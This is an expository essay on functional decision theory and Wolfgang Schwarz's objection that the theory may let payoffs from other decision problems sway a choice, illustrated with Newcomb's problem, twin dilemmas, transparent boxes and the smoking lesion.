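# Functional decision theory and payoffs from other decision problems

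## What does functional decision theory ask an agent to suppose?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of how to choose rationally, given what an agent believes and wants. An agent who follows it treats her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function, her decision function, and asks which output would have the best expected result. Someone else may compute the same function, either by reasoning exactly as she does or by working through her reasoning in advance to predict her choice. An FDT agent also takes account of what that person would choose or predict given each output.

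Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) set the theory out at length in *Functional Decision Theory*. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work. Benjamin Levinstein and Soares (2020) later presented the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In a workshop version of that paper, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe FDT as the successor to Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory" and a generalisation of Wei Dai's "updateless decision theory".

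Functional decision theory has two older rivals. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act she would be most glad to learn she had performed. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. The three theories agree on most everyday choices, because only the effects of her act vary with it. They can recommend different acts when something else also varies with her act, and the usual example is an accurate prediction of what she will do.

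### Three ways of supposing an act

To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent performed the act, and add up the results. An agent who maximises expected utility performs the act with the highest total. In symbols, for an act *a*, possible outcomes *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on, and observations *x*:

$$\mathrm{EU}(a)=\sum_{j} P(a\hookrightarrow o_j;\,x)\cdot U(o_j)$$

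*U* measures how much the agent values an outcome, and the hooked arrow stands for the supposition that she performs *a*. EDT, CDT and FDT share the formula and disagree only about how to interpret the arrow. Following the philosopher James Joyce, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the three theories as rival views about the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate her acts.

There is more than one way to suppose something. In their example, an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you *learned* that she had picked up the $1, you would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000 each. But if you ask what *would have happened* had she picked up the $1 instead of the $100, the answer is that she would have been $99 poorer. An EDT agent supposes her acts in the first way. CDT and FDT agents suppose them in the second,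 but disagree about what else would have been different.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick put into print in 1969, brings the difference out. An agent stands in front of a transparent box, A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice, and put the million in box B if and only if she forecast that the agent would leave box A behind. The predictor has since gone away. With dollars standing for utility, the agent faces these payoffs:

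| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Some conditions usually go unstated, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells them out. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes after the prediction. The agent has ample time to think after that point, so her thinking cannot affect the prediction. And the predictor is equally reliable about people who take one box and people who take two. Neal also remarks that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus on what the agent should do. (He himself favours taking both boxes in every version that somebody could stage with present technology.)

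An EDT agent treats her act as evidence about what is in the box. If she learned that she had taken one box, she would be 99% confident that it was full, so one-boxing has an expected utility of $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both, she would be sure of $1,000 and have a 1% chance of another million, so two-boxing has an expected utility of $11,000, and she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure when discussing EDT, apparently a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same sum when discussing FDT.) She must assign each act a nonzero probability beforehand, because she cannot condition on an act that she is certain she will not perform.

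A CDT agent starts from the fact that box B is already full or already empty, and that nothing she does now will alter it. Write *p* for her probability that it is full. She uses the same *p* whichever act she is considering:

- taking only box B is worth *p* × $1,000,000;
- taking both is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The second is larger by $1,000 for every value of *p*, so she takes both boxes. She and the predictor can both foresee this, so her *p* should be low, and she typically gets $1,000. A low *p* doesn't change her decision, because taking both boxes still yields $1,000 more.

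An FDT agent agrees with the causal theorist that her act has no effect on the box, but she still takes only one box. Her reason differs from the EDT agent's and is easiest to see in a case without boxes.

### Twins and calculators

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other reasons as she does, from the same considerations. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing.

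A CDT agent defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each. An FDT agent instead asks how the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude. Depending on the conclusion, either both cooperate or both defect. She does better if both cooperate, so she cooperates. She never seriously considers defecting while her twin cooperates, since that would require the same function to give two different outputs for the same input.

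Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design and they exchange no signals, but if both work properly, both will display 7336. Someone who sees one display can be confident about the other, though not certain, since a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit. Such occasional faults only weaken the correlation between the two displays.

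Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe copies down whatever her calculator displays, what she writes depends on the output both causally and subjunctively. But subjunctive dependence doesn't require a causal connection between the systems. Two calculators on Earth could be traced back to a shared history, but two at opposite ends of the universe, built by humans and by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently, would give the same answers just as reliably.

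The relation is also narrower than correlation. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, a calculator in Tokyo is pink too. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink.

The predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem, like the twin's choice, depends on what the agent's decision function outputs, much as the second calculator's display depends on what the sum comes to. The predictor need not literally run the function, but she has an accurate representation of it (a mental model, some notes, a simulation) and bases her forecast on what that representation does. The forecast can depend on the function even though the predictor made the forecast yesterday. An FDT agent does not believe that a signal travels back from her choice to the predictor.

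How the predictor makes her forecast does matter, though. Levinstein and Soares describe a variant in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. The agent has blue eyes and knows all this. The predictor may be as accurate as before, but her forecast no longer depends on the output of the agent's decision function, so an FDT agent takes both boxes.

### What changes under the supposition

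An FDT agent imagines taking an act by changing the output of her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares write that she must alter "all and only those things" that subjunctively depend on that output, and she holds everything else fixed. They present this rule as an analogue of the one for CDT, under which an agent changes her act and whatever is causally downstream of it.

Both halves of the rule have work to do. Because she must change *all* the things that depend on the output, she may not imagine herself taking both boxes while the forecast stays as it was. Yudkowsky and Soares compare that to imagining that a working calculator, asked for 6288 + 1048, displays 3159 while the sum is still 7336. And because she must change *only* those things, she parts company with EDT. The textbook illustration is the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion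 both makes people love smoking and tends to give them a fatal cancer. An EDT agent refrains from smoking, since learning that she smoked would be bad news about the lesion. An FDT agent smokes. The lesion contains no model of her reasoning, and she would be just as likely to have it if her function had given a different output. (Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem badly confused as philosophers usually state it, and keep it mainly for its historical importance.)

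They make the rule exact by adapting a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl represents an agent's view of the world as a probability distribution *P* together with a graph *G*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. His operator *do* sets one variable to a chosen value, follows the arrows outward from it, and recomputes every variable that it reaches. It leaves all the others alone. With *V* for the utility of the outcome and *x* for the agent's observations, CDT becomes:

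$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\big)$$

In words: for each available act *a*, set the variable for the agent's bodily act to *a*, work out the expected utility given what she has observed, and choose the act for which it is highest. The corresponding equation for FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares number (4), is:

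$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

For each act *a*, the agent supposes that the decision function outputs *a* when its input is *P*, *G* and *x*, and works out the expected utility under that supposition. It then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Levinstein and Soares use the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action" to sum up the difference from CDT.

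The graph must now include arrows for logical and mathematical dependence as well as causation, and the agent receives it as part of the input. The underlining marks the expression inside the *do* operator as the name of a variable in her model, which stands for the output of the calculation she is carrying out. To support this kind of self-reference, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem of Stephen Kleene's that shows how to build structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. The agent can have a variable for her output without yet knowing its value.

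Yudkowsky and Soares apply this method to Newcomb's problem with an FDT agent they call Fiona. In her graph, one arrow runs from the variable for the function's output to her act and another runs to the prediction, which determines what is in box B.

1. She sets the output to "one box". The change passes along both arrows. Her act becomes one-boxing, and the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99. The expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
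2. She sets the output to "two boxes". Her act becomes two-boxing, and the probability that box B is full becomes 0.01. The expected utility is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So the function outputs "one box", and Fiona leaves the $1,000 behind.

Fiona can follow this argument, so she is nearly sure that she will take one box, and 99% sure that the box is full. It may seem that she should then switch and take both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this objection confuses what she believes with what she supposes. She believes that the box is full, but to evaluate two-boxing she must suppose that her function outputs "two boxes". The forecast changes with that output, so under that supposition the box is probably empty.

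### One output for one input

In equation (4), the function's input is the agent's probabilities *P*, her graph *G* and her observations *x*. Her utilities also count, and enter the equation through *V*. Levinstein and Soares write the supposition as "MyAlgorithm(input) = *a*". In the manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, they describe the input as a list of whatever may affect the agent's decision, such as her probability function, her utility function and her observations. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses the more compact notation FDT(*x*), where *x* is the whole structure of the problem.

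A *decision problem*, in this sense, consists of everything the function receives as input, namely the agent's beliefs, her model of what depends on what, her utilities and her observations. The function's *answer* is the act it outputs for that input. Any change in the input makes a different decision problem, so Newcomb's problem with $1,000 in box A and Newcomb's problem with $2,000 in box A are different decision problems, even if the answer to both is "one box".

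The supposition in equation (4) is accordingly quite specific. The agent does not suppose that she is in general a person who takes single boxes, or that she has some other decision function. She supposes that this function, for this input, yields *a*. The *do* operator sets one variable, and the name of that variable includes the input. If her observations change from *x* to *y*, she moves to a different variable, the one for her function's output when its input is *P*, *G* and *y*. (A CDT agent would go on intervening on the same variable, her act, and would condition on *y* where she had conditioned on *x*.)

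The principle about copies has the same restriction. Levinstein and Soares say that multiple instances of a function move in "subjunctive lock-step", meaning that if one copy were to output *a* on a given input, the others would output *a* on that input too. So the argument about twins, as stated, works only if Fiona's twin faces the same problem she does.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a *policy*, which specifies an act for every observation she might make. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this version, but they define and apply equation (4) for single acts.

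### Supposing the impossible

If the agent in the earlier example had picked up the $1 bill, the world would have been slightly different, but still possible. An FDT agent instead supposes that her function gives a certain output. As Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, what a function outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact, and mathematical facts could not have been otherwise. Fiona's function outputs "one box" when she feeds it Newcomb's problem, so there is no possible world in which it outputs "two boxes" for that input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 equals 3159. Yet she has to suppose that it outputs "two boxes" to work out that two-boxing is worth $11,000.

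Philosophers call a supposition of this sort, that something impossible is the case, *counterpossible*. When MIRI announced the theory in 2017, it compared the task to asking how the world would look on different assumptions about which number is the largest in the set {1, 2, 3}. Fiona needs both of her suppositions, and one of them is impossible, but she does not know which until she has finished deliberating.

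Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Fiona gains nothing by supposing instead that she has a different decision function, although that at least seems possible, since people do reason in different ways. The predictor forecast the output of the function she actually has. If she imagines having another function while the forecast stays the same, she breaks the connection between forecast and act that the theory is meant to respect. To keep that connection, she must imagine the predictor forecasting as though her actual function behaved like the other one, which again means supposing something impossible about her actual function.

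There is no generally accepted account of how to reason from such suppositions, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either that claim or its negation is likely a contradiction. They also think an FDT agent may need only a small part of the general skill. She has to answer questions like "How would this predictor's forecast of my act change if my function had a different output?", which people already do fairly well when they notice that somebody is predicting them.

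## What is the objection from payoffs in other decision problems?

When Fiona supposes that her function outputs "two boxes" for Newcomb's problem, she supposes something about only one input. Her function also has an output for every other decision problem she might face. In 2018 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asked, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, whether she may assume that those other outputs stay the same.

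Schwarz works on decision theory himself, and he had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions. They rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of revision, and he then published an edited version of his referee report on his blog. (The manuscript he quotes differs in places from the version of 2017.)

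### A question about P and P′

The second of the six complaints in Schwarz's referee report is that Yudkowsky and Soares explain too little about how an agent should revise her probabilities when she supposes that FDT gives a certain output. Schwarz supports this complaint with three worries. The first two are that anything might follow from an impossible supposition, and that the probabilities revised on one might not obey the laws of probability. The third is about generality and would arise even if the supposition were possible.

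Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently. To suppose that someone had not struck a match at noon, you leave the morning as it was, remove the flame, and work out what would have happened next. But the hypothesis that a function outputs A for problem P covers everyone who ever runs the function on P, so there is no single time or place at which to make the change. Schwarz thinks we have no good models for supposing general propositions of this sort.

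Schwarz closes with an example in which FDT outputs B for problem P and B′ for a different problem P′. An agent supposes, contrary to mathematical fact, that FDT outputs A for P. If she cannot also hold fixed that it outputs B′ for P′, Schwarz writes, FDT will sometimes tell her to do one thing because of what she would gain by doing something else "in a different kind of decision problem".

The example goes further than the worry it illustrates. A functional decision theorist wants the hypothesis to cover everyone who faces P, because the argument about twins depends on this. Whether the hypothesis also changes the answer to P′ is a separate question.

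### Whose answer does the payoff depend on?

FDT agents often choose an act for the sake of money that the act does not cause anyone to pay. They do this in several quite different kinds of case, and Schwarz's objection here is not to all of them.

In Newcomb's problem, Fiona leaves $1,000 behind because of what a predictor did yesterday. The predictor was forecasting her answer to Newcomb's problem, so the million depends on the output she is now choosing and on no other output of her function. Yudkowsky and Soares defend her choice by arguing that the predictor rewards people for predictably taking one box, regardless of how or why they do so.

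A payoff can also depend on the choices of other people who face the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who must each decide whether to pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. If the agents know that they all follow CDT, none of them will vote unless they were already convinced that the others would. If they know that they all follow FDT, they treat the ten choices as depending on one output. Each gains $999,000 if that output is "vote" and nothing if it is "stay at home", so they vote even if none of them is altruistic.

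In a second case, the other person faces a different decision from Fiona's. Fiona is alone with the $1 bill and the $100 bill from the earlier example, and may take one of them. Her twin, who has the same decision function, faces Newcomb's problem in another city. Both want Fiona to have as much money as possible, and the twin will send her any winnings from Newcomb's problem. The twin knows nothing about the bills. Nobody has predicted which bill Fiona will take, and nobody else faces that choice.

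Fiona should obviously take the $100. Her twin will take one box, as FDT agents do, and can expect to win $990,000 whichever bill Fiona picks up. But this assumes that the twin's answer stays put when Fiona supposes an answer of her own. Suppose that Fiona's graph instead has an arrow from her function's output for the bills to its output for Newcomb's problem, on the thought that a function that went for the larger sum here would also go for the extra $1,000 there. Her expected utilities are then quite different:

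| Output that Fiona supposes | If the twin's answer stays the same | If the twin's answer changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the $100" | $100 + $990,000 = $990,100 | $100 + $11,000 = $11,100 |
| "Take the $1" | $1 + $990,000 = $990,001 | $1 + $990,000 = $990,001 |

With the arrow in her graph, Fiona takes the $1, giving up $99 because of what one-boxing earns in a problem unrelated to her bills. In Schwarz's notation, P is the choice between the bills and P′ is Newcomb's problem. B is taking the $1, B′ is taking one box, and A is taking the $100. The objection is about *cross-problem payoffs* like the twin's winnings, which arise in one decision problem but which an agent counts for or against an act in another.

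Even a weak link between the two answers can lead Fiona to give up the $99. She expects $979,000 less if her twin takes both boxes, so she will take the $1 if supposing the answer "take the $100" lowers her confidence in the twin's one-boxing by slightly more than one part in 10,000. Experience won't correct her. She takes the $1, her twin takes one box, and the money arrives, as her graph implied. She never takes the $100, so she never tests the doubtful part of the graph, which concerns what would happen if she did.

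Some cases are harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an agent who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym session at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen sessions. A CDT agent always skips, because he doesn't think going today will cause his future selves to go. Fiona goes, because she reasons that if today's decision doesn't differ in any relevant way from later ones, she will keep going if she goes today. Three dozen sessions cost her only $36,000.

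Strictly, though, next week's decision is a different problem, because by then she will have made different observations. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently don't want every difference in the input to matter here, but they give no test for which ones do. The gym case seems sensible because the two decisions are so alike. Schwarz's conclusion is about a different *kind* of problem, and it is more troubling the less P and P′ have in common.

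### The argument as a dilemma

Schwarz asks a question and says what follows from one answer to it. Spelled out, with the other answer included, the argument might go like this:

1. FDT outputs B for problem P, and B′ for a different problem P′.
2. To evaluate A in P, an FDT agent must suppose that FDT outputs A for P.
3. Under that supposition, either FDT still outputs B′ for P′, whatever the two problems are, or for some pairs of problems it may output something else.
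4. If the answer to P′ always stays the same, something must keep it the same, and defenders of FDT owe an account of what that is.
5. If the answer to P′ may change, then any payoff that depends on that answer may change as well.
6. An FDT agent counts every payoff that changes under her supposition.
7. So if the answer to P′ may change, she will sometimes choose an act in P because of what some act earns in P′.
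8. It is irrational to choose an act for that reason.

The two options in step 3 are the *separate-answers reading*, on which supposing a different answer to one problem leaves the answers to all others unchanged, and the *linked-answers reading*, on which it can change them. Schwarz supplies only step 1, the question behind step 3, and the claim that the linked-answers reading leads to the conclusion in step 7; the rest of the argument is a reconstruction.

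Step 1 has a complication, because FDT's output for P can depend on which reading is right. In the example, FDT outputs "take the $100" on the separate-answers reading and "take the $1" on the linked-answers reading, given Fiona's arrow. So we can't always establish FDT's actual answers before asking about the supposition, because agents reach those answers by making such suppositions. This doesn't damage the argument, but whoever constructs an example must check that B is FDT's output for P on the reading at issue.

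Step 2 follows from equation (4). In another of his complaints, Schwarz himself recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares define the expected utility of A this way, by supposing that FDT outputs A in problem P rather than that the agent performs A. They sometimes write as if the two suppositions were equivalent, but he thinks they are not.

Step 3 is compatible with the objection that there is no general truth about whether answers change together because it all depends on the agent's graph. For any two problems, a change in one answer either can or cannot affect the other on the agent's graph, and even a slight change in probability counts as an effect.

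Step 4 is easier for a defender to dispute. The answer to P′ may stay the same even if nobody has explained why. Equation (4) gives every input its own variable, and a defender may hope that this is explanation enough. Schwarz only asks whether the separate-answers reading is available and doesn't argue against it.

Steps 5 and 6 follow from the rule that an FDT agent changes all and only the things that depend on the output. She maximises the expected value of *V*, her utility for the whole outcome, and the equation doesn't exclude payoffs from other problems. Schwarz is right to say "sometimes", though, because a change in the answer to P′ often won't affect her choice. It will do so only if she believes that something she cares about depends on that answer, the change favours one of her acts over another, and the stakes in P′ outweigh those in P.

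Step 8 is a judgement about rationality, and defenders of FDT already reject similar judgements, such as the causal decision theorist's view that it is irrational to leave $1,000 in box A because of a prediction that nobody can now change. If the answers to the two problems really did depend on each other, as the displays of two calculators depend on one sum, a defender could say that Fiona is right to take the $1. Her choice looks absurd mainly because there is no good reason to believe in the arrow. So step 8 is more plausible if it is weakened to the claim that it is irrational to choose an act for that reason *unless the two answers really depend on each other*. We can apply this weaker version only if we know when they do.

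### Incomplete, unattractive or inconsistent?

A critic could use this argument to accuse FDT of being incomplete, of giving bad advice, or of breaking its own rule.

Schwarz explicitly accuses FDT of being incomplete, and Yudkowsky and Soares more or less concede this. They write that their equation works given a graph that accurately describes how changing a logical variable affects the others. They do not yet know how to construct such a graph, or whether anyone can do so satisfactorily within Pearl's framework, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. In the abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares likewise acknowledge that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar.

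A causal decision theorist needs a graph too, but Pearl has explained how to work one out from observation and experiment. It is hard to see what the corresponding experiment would be for functional decision theory. If you rewrite a program so that it outputs A for P and then run it on P′, you learn what a different function outputs for P′, not what the original function would have output for P′ if it had output A for P.

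Schwarz only implies the complaint about bad advice. He states the consequence and leaves readers to object to it, whereas elsewhere in the same piece he calls some of FDT's recommendations "insane". The complaint also applies only on the linked-answers reading.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can design a decision problem that punishes an agent for behaving rationally in a different one. Their example is a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They say no decision theory is safe from such cases, so they leave them out when comparing how well agents do under different theories. That is reasonable for comparing theories, but it does not help an agent who has to act. Fiona still has to pick up one of the bills, and how she should choose depends on whether her twin's answer stays the same.

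Finally, FDT does not contradict itself if, as on the linked-answers reading, an agent changes her answer to a problem she isn't considering. A critic might think it does, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that she holds "everything else" fixed. Schwarz also uses the words "hold fixed", but he does not accuse them of inconsistency. The rule covers only what does not subjunctively depend on the output in question. If the answer to P′ depends on the answer to P, she follows the rule by changing both. If it doesn't, and she changes it anyway, the error is in her graph, not in the rule. A critic can fairly object that the rule doesn't settle which answers depend on which, but that is the complaint about incompleteness again.

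### Has anyone answered it?

Readers commented on Schwarz's post from January 2019 to November 2022, arguing mostly about blackmail, a case in which a woman faces the same choice her father faced, and whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents. None of them answered the question about P and P′.

One exchange comes close to this objection. A commenter who signs as D describes an aircraft with three identical autopilots that issue commands many times a second and act by majority vote. D worries that an FDT autopilot considering whether to turn on a motor might have to suppose that all the autopilots had issued the same command in all similar past circumstances, which would contradict its instrument readings. Schwarz, discussing a version with three human pilots who vote on whether to divert, replies that if FDT advised them to divert, they would presumably have voted to divert in earlier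 rounds too.

But that follows directly only if the earlier rounds were the same problem. Instrument readings change from moment to moment, so strictly speaking each round gives the function a new input, and the earlier rounds are instances of P′. Schwarz had asked four years earlier whether those rounds change too. He agrees with D that FDT may do badly where the right act is finely tuned to the actual past and present, though he would like a simple example to confirm it.

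In 2022, a defender of FDT wrote a long reply to Schwarz that went through his examples but left out the technical questions as irrelevant to the reply's purpose. Schwarz answered that they are relevant because they show that FDT, unlike CDT and EDT, is not yet a theory but an underdeveloped sketch, and he doubted that anyone could spell it out properly. The defender responded that the reply was meant only to address points that were clearly wrong or unfair, and that the questions might well matter in general.

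Both of them have a point. In Newcomb's problem and the blackmail cases, the disputed payoffs depend on what the agent would do in that same problem, so two people can argue about whether to take one box without first agreeing on what happens to the function's answers to other problems. When a payoff depends on the answer to a different problem, as it does for Fiona and her twin, they have to settle that question before they can say what FDT recommends.

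The same difficulty affects a more ambitious defence. In October 2022 a commenter whom Schwarz addresses as James compared thought experiments to the unit tests programmers run on their code. He proposed formalising a decision theory until it becomes a program that takes a thought experiment as input and outputs a strategy, and then seeing how well the strategy scores. He claimed that FDT passes every such test and that its rivals don't. Schwarz replied that we have fully precise formulations of CDT and EDT, but not of FDT. James's own standard supports this reply, because anyone who wanted to run the program on Fiona's choice between the bills would first have to specify in it whether her twin's answer changes.

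Other writers on FDT's impossible suppositions have focused on different problems. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, mentions in a parenthesis the argument that no probability function could represent these suppositions, then moves on to his other objections. Kocurek, though a causal decision theorist, tries to solve that problem for FDT, but he doesn't discuss P and P′. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a recent defence written partly in response to Schwarz and MacAskill, concedes that FDT as stated relies on counterpossible reasoning. It drops that reasoning and instead has the agent look for processes in the world that demonstrably match her own. This changes the theory and doesn't address what the original version implies about B′.

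## Can the theory hold its answers to other problems fixed?

Equation (4) gives every input its own variable, but the notation allows an arrow from one of these variables to another. In two of Yudkowsky and Soares's worked examples, Fiona's graph contains two outputs of her function, so they had to decide whether to draw an arrow between them. They left it out both times, and their calculations are the best evidence that they intend the separate-answers reading.

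### The transparent boxes

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which comes from Gary Drescher, Fiona can see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that Fiona would leave the $1,000 in box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose Fiona sees the million. A CDT or EDT agent in her place would take both boxes.

Fiona has one variable for her function's output when she sees a full box and another for its output when she sees an empty one. Arrows run from both to her act, since she might act on either output. The prediction determines what she sees, and therefore which output she acts on. No arrow joins the two outputs.

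Fiona responds to what she sees only by switching variables, so her sums still include the cases in which box B is empty. To work out her payoff in those cases, she needs to know what she would do if she saw that box B was empty. Let *q* be the probability she assigns to taking both boxes in that situation.

1. She supposes that her output for a full box is "one box". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this, fills the box, and Fiona gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the box is empty, and she gets $1,000 if she then takes both. The total is $990,000 + 0.01*q* × $1,000.
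2. She supposes that her output for a full box is "two boxes". With probability 0.01 the predictor gets it wrong, fills the box, and Fiona gets $1,001,000, which contributes $10,010. With probability 0.99 the box is empty, and again she gets $1,000 if she takes both. The total is $10,010 + 0.99*q* × $1,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the first term as "$110,00", a misprint.)

The first total is larger by at least $979,010 whatever *q* is, so Fiona takes one box with the million in plain view.

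The same *q* appears in both lines because Fiona changes only her answer for a full box and leaves the probability of her answer for an empty one unchanged. If the two answers changed together, *q* would be 0 in the first line and 1 in the second, and the totals would be $990,000 and $11,000. She would still take one box, so her choice here doesn't show whether the theory holds her other answer fixed.

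Yudkowsky and Soares say in passing that the correct value of *q* is 1, and leave readers to check. Their value is right only if Fiona's answer for a full box stays fixed while she decides what to do about an empty one. If that answer is fixed at "one box", supposing "two boxes" for the empty box gains her $1,000 in the 1% of cases where she sees one, or $10 in expectation, so she takes both and *q* is 1. But if the two answers change together, supposing "two boxes" for the empty box means supposing it for the full one too, which is worth $11,000 in expectation, while supposing "one box" is worth $990,000. Fiona would then leave the $1,000 and go home with nothing, for the sake of what she would have found in a full box, and *q* would be 0.

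These two inputs differ only in what Fiona sees in the box. Her probabilities, graph and utilities are the same in both. If she may hold her answer to one fixed while varying her answer to the other, even with inputs this similar, it is hard to see why she couldn't do so for problems with less in common.

### Smokers with and without the lesion

The smoking lesion problem is a second test. The lesion makes people love smoking, and Yudkowsky and Soares represent this with two utility functions. Someone with the lesion values smoking at $1,000, and someone without it values smoking at −$1. Both value not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. Fiona can't tell by introspection which utilities she has, so she doesn't know which of two inputs her function is receiving. Her graph has a variable for each input. If she has the lesion, she does what the function outputs for the first input, and if she doesn't,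 she does what it outputs for the second.

The published calculation covers the case in which the agent has the lesion. Let *p* be her probability of having the lesion and *q* her probability that she would smoke without it. People with the lesion avoid cancer 1% of the time, which is worth an expected $10,000, and people without it avoid cancer 99% of the time, which is worth an expected $990,000. Neither *p* nor the risk of cancer changes with her answer. The middle column below gives the published sums, and the right-hand column gives the sums if her answers with and without the lesion changed together.

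| Output supposed for the input with the lesion | The other answer stays the same | The other answer changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Smoke" | *p* × $11,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000) | *p* × $11,000 + (1 − *p*) × $991,000 |
| "Refrain" | *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000) | *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × $990,000 |
| Gain from smoking | *p* × $1,000 | $1,000 |

Fiona smokes whether her answer for the other input stays fixed or changes with this one, but the size of the gain differs. Yudkowsky and Soares give the gain as *p* × $1,000, where $1,000 is the value of smoking and *p* is the probability that the output she is choosing controls her act. If she thinks she has a one in ten chance of having the lesion, the gain is $100. If the two answers changed together, she would gain the full $1,000, because supposing "smoke" for one input would mean she smoked in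 both cases.

This example also has the form of Schwarz's question. Smoking costs a person without the lesion a dollar, so the correct value of *q* is 0. The function therefore outputs "smoke" for one input and "refrain" for the other. When Fiona supposes that it outputs "refrain" for the first, she holds its output for the second fixed.

### The case for leaving out the arrow

The published models therefore hold other answers fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the graph that way without giving an argument for it. They say they use the simplest world-models that accurately capture each dilemma, so the missing arrow might be only a simplification. Omitting it changes the value of *q* for the transparent boxes and the gain from smoking, but doesn't change either of the choices they work out.

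A defender could argue that FDT can hold its answers to other problems fixed. An FDT agent changes her twin's answer along with her own because otherwise she would be imagining one function with two outputs for the same input. She can change the answer to P and keep the answer to P′ without that contradiction. A function from problems to acts is in effect a table with a row for each problem, and it is still a function if you change one row. So the reason for changing her twin's answer is no reason to change any other row, and the rule is that she changes only what depends on the output.

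This argument shows that Fiona can hold the other rows fixed without giving her function two outputs for one input, but not that those rows would have stayed the same. In functional decision theory, one rule generates every row, and a rule that gave a different output for P might well have given different outputs for other problems.

Defenders also have a motive for the separate-answers reading. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who will face Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion problem, and they say that the agent who does best takes one box and smokes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently do both, because in each problem she chooses whether to take a sure $1,000 after something she can't causally affect has settled whether she gets a million. FDT is supposed to show that she can. But suppose she thinks that if her function took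 the sure $1,000 in one problem, it would take it in the other too. Then she has a reason not to smoke, because smoking would go with two-boxing and a loss of $979,000 in Newcomb's problem. Defenders need her answers to the two problems to be separate in order to keep their best-known result for this agent, but that need is hardly evidence that the answers are separate.

### Twins in slightly different rooms

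A strict version of the separate-answers reading has a serious problem, because it treats the twins' choices as outputs for two different inputs. Fiona's input includes everything she believes and has observed, and her twin is in another room, perhaps with a different view from the window. Even their models of the dilemma differ slightly, because Fiona's variable for "the other prisoner" stands for her twin, and her twin's stands for Fiona. (Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar remark about their CDT and EDT agents in Newcomb's problem. Carl's model contains a predictor who has been thinking about Carl, and Eve's contains one who has been thinking about Eve.)

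If Fiona holds her twin's answer fixed, the argument for cooperating fails. She then makes the same calculation as a causal decision theorist, in which defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does.

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. The predictor made her model yesterday, without knowing how the boxes would smell or what Fiona would have for breakfast. If she ran the function on an approximate description of Fiona's situation, her forecast depends on the function's output for that description, not for Fiona's actual input. In that case, Fiona holds the forecast fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor's 99% accuracy doesn't change this, because an FDT agent ignores correlations that don't come from subjunctive dependence.

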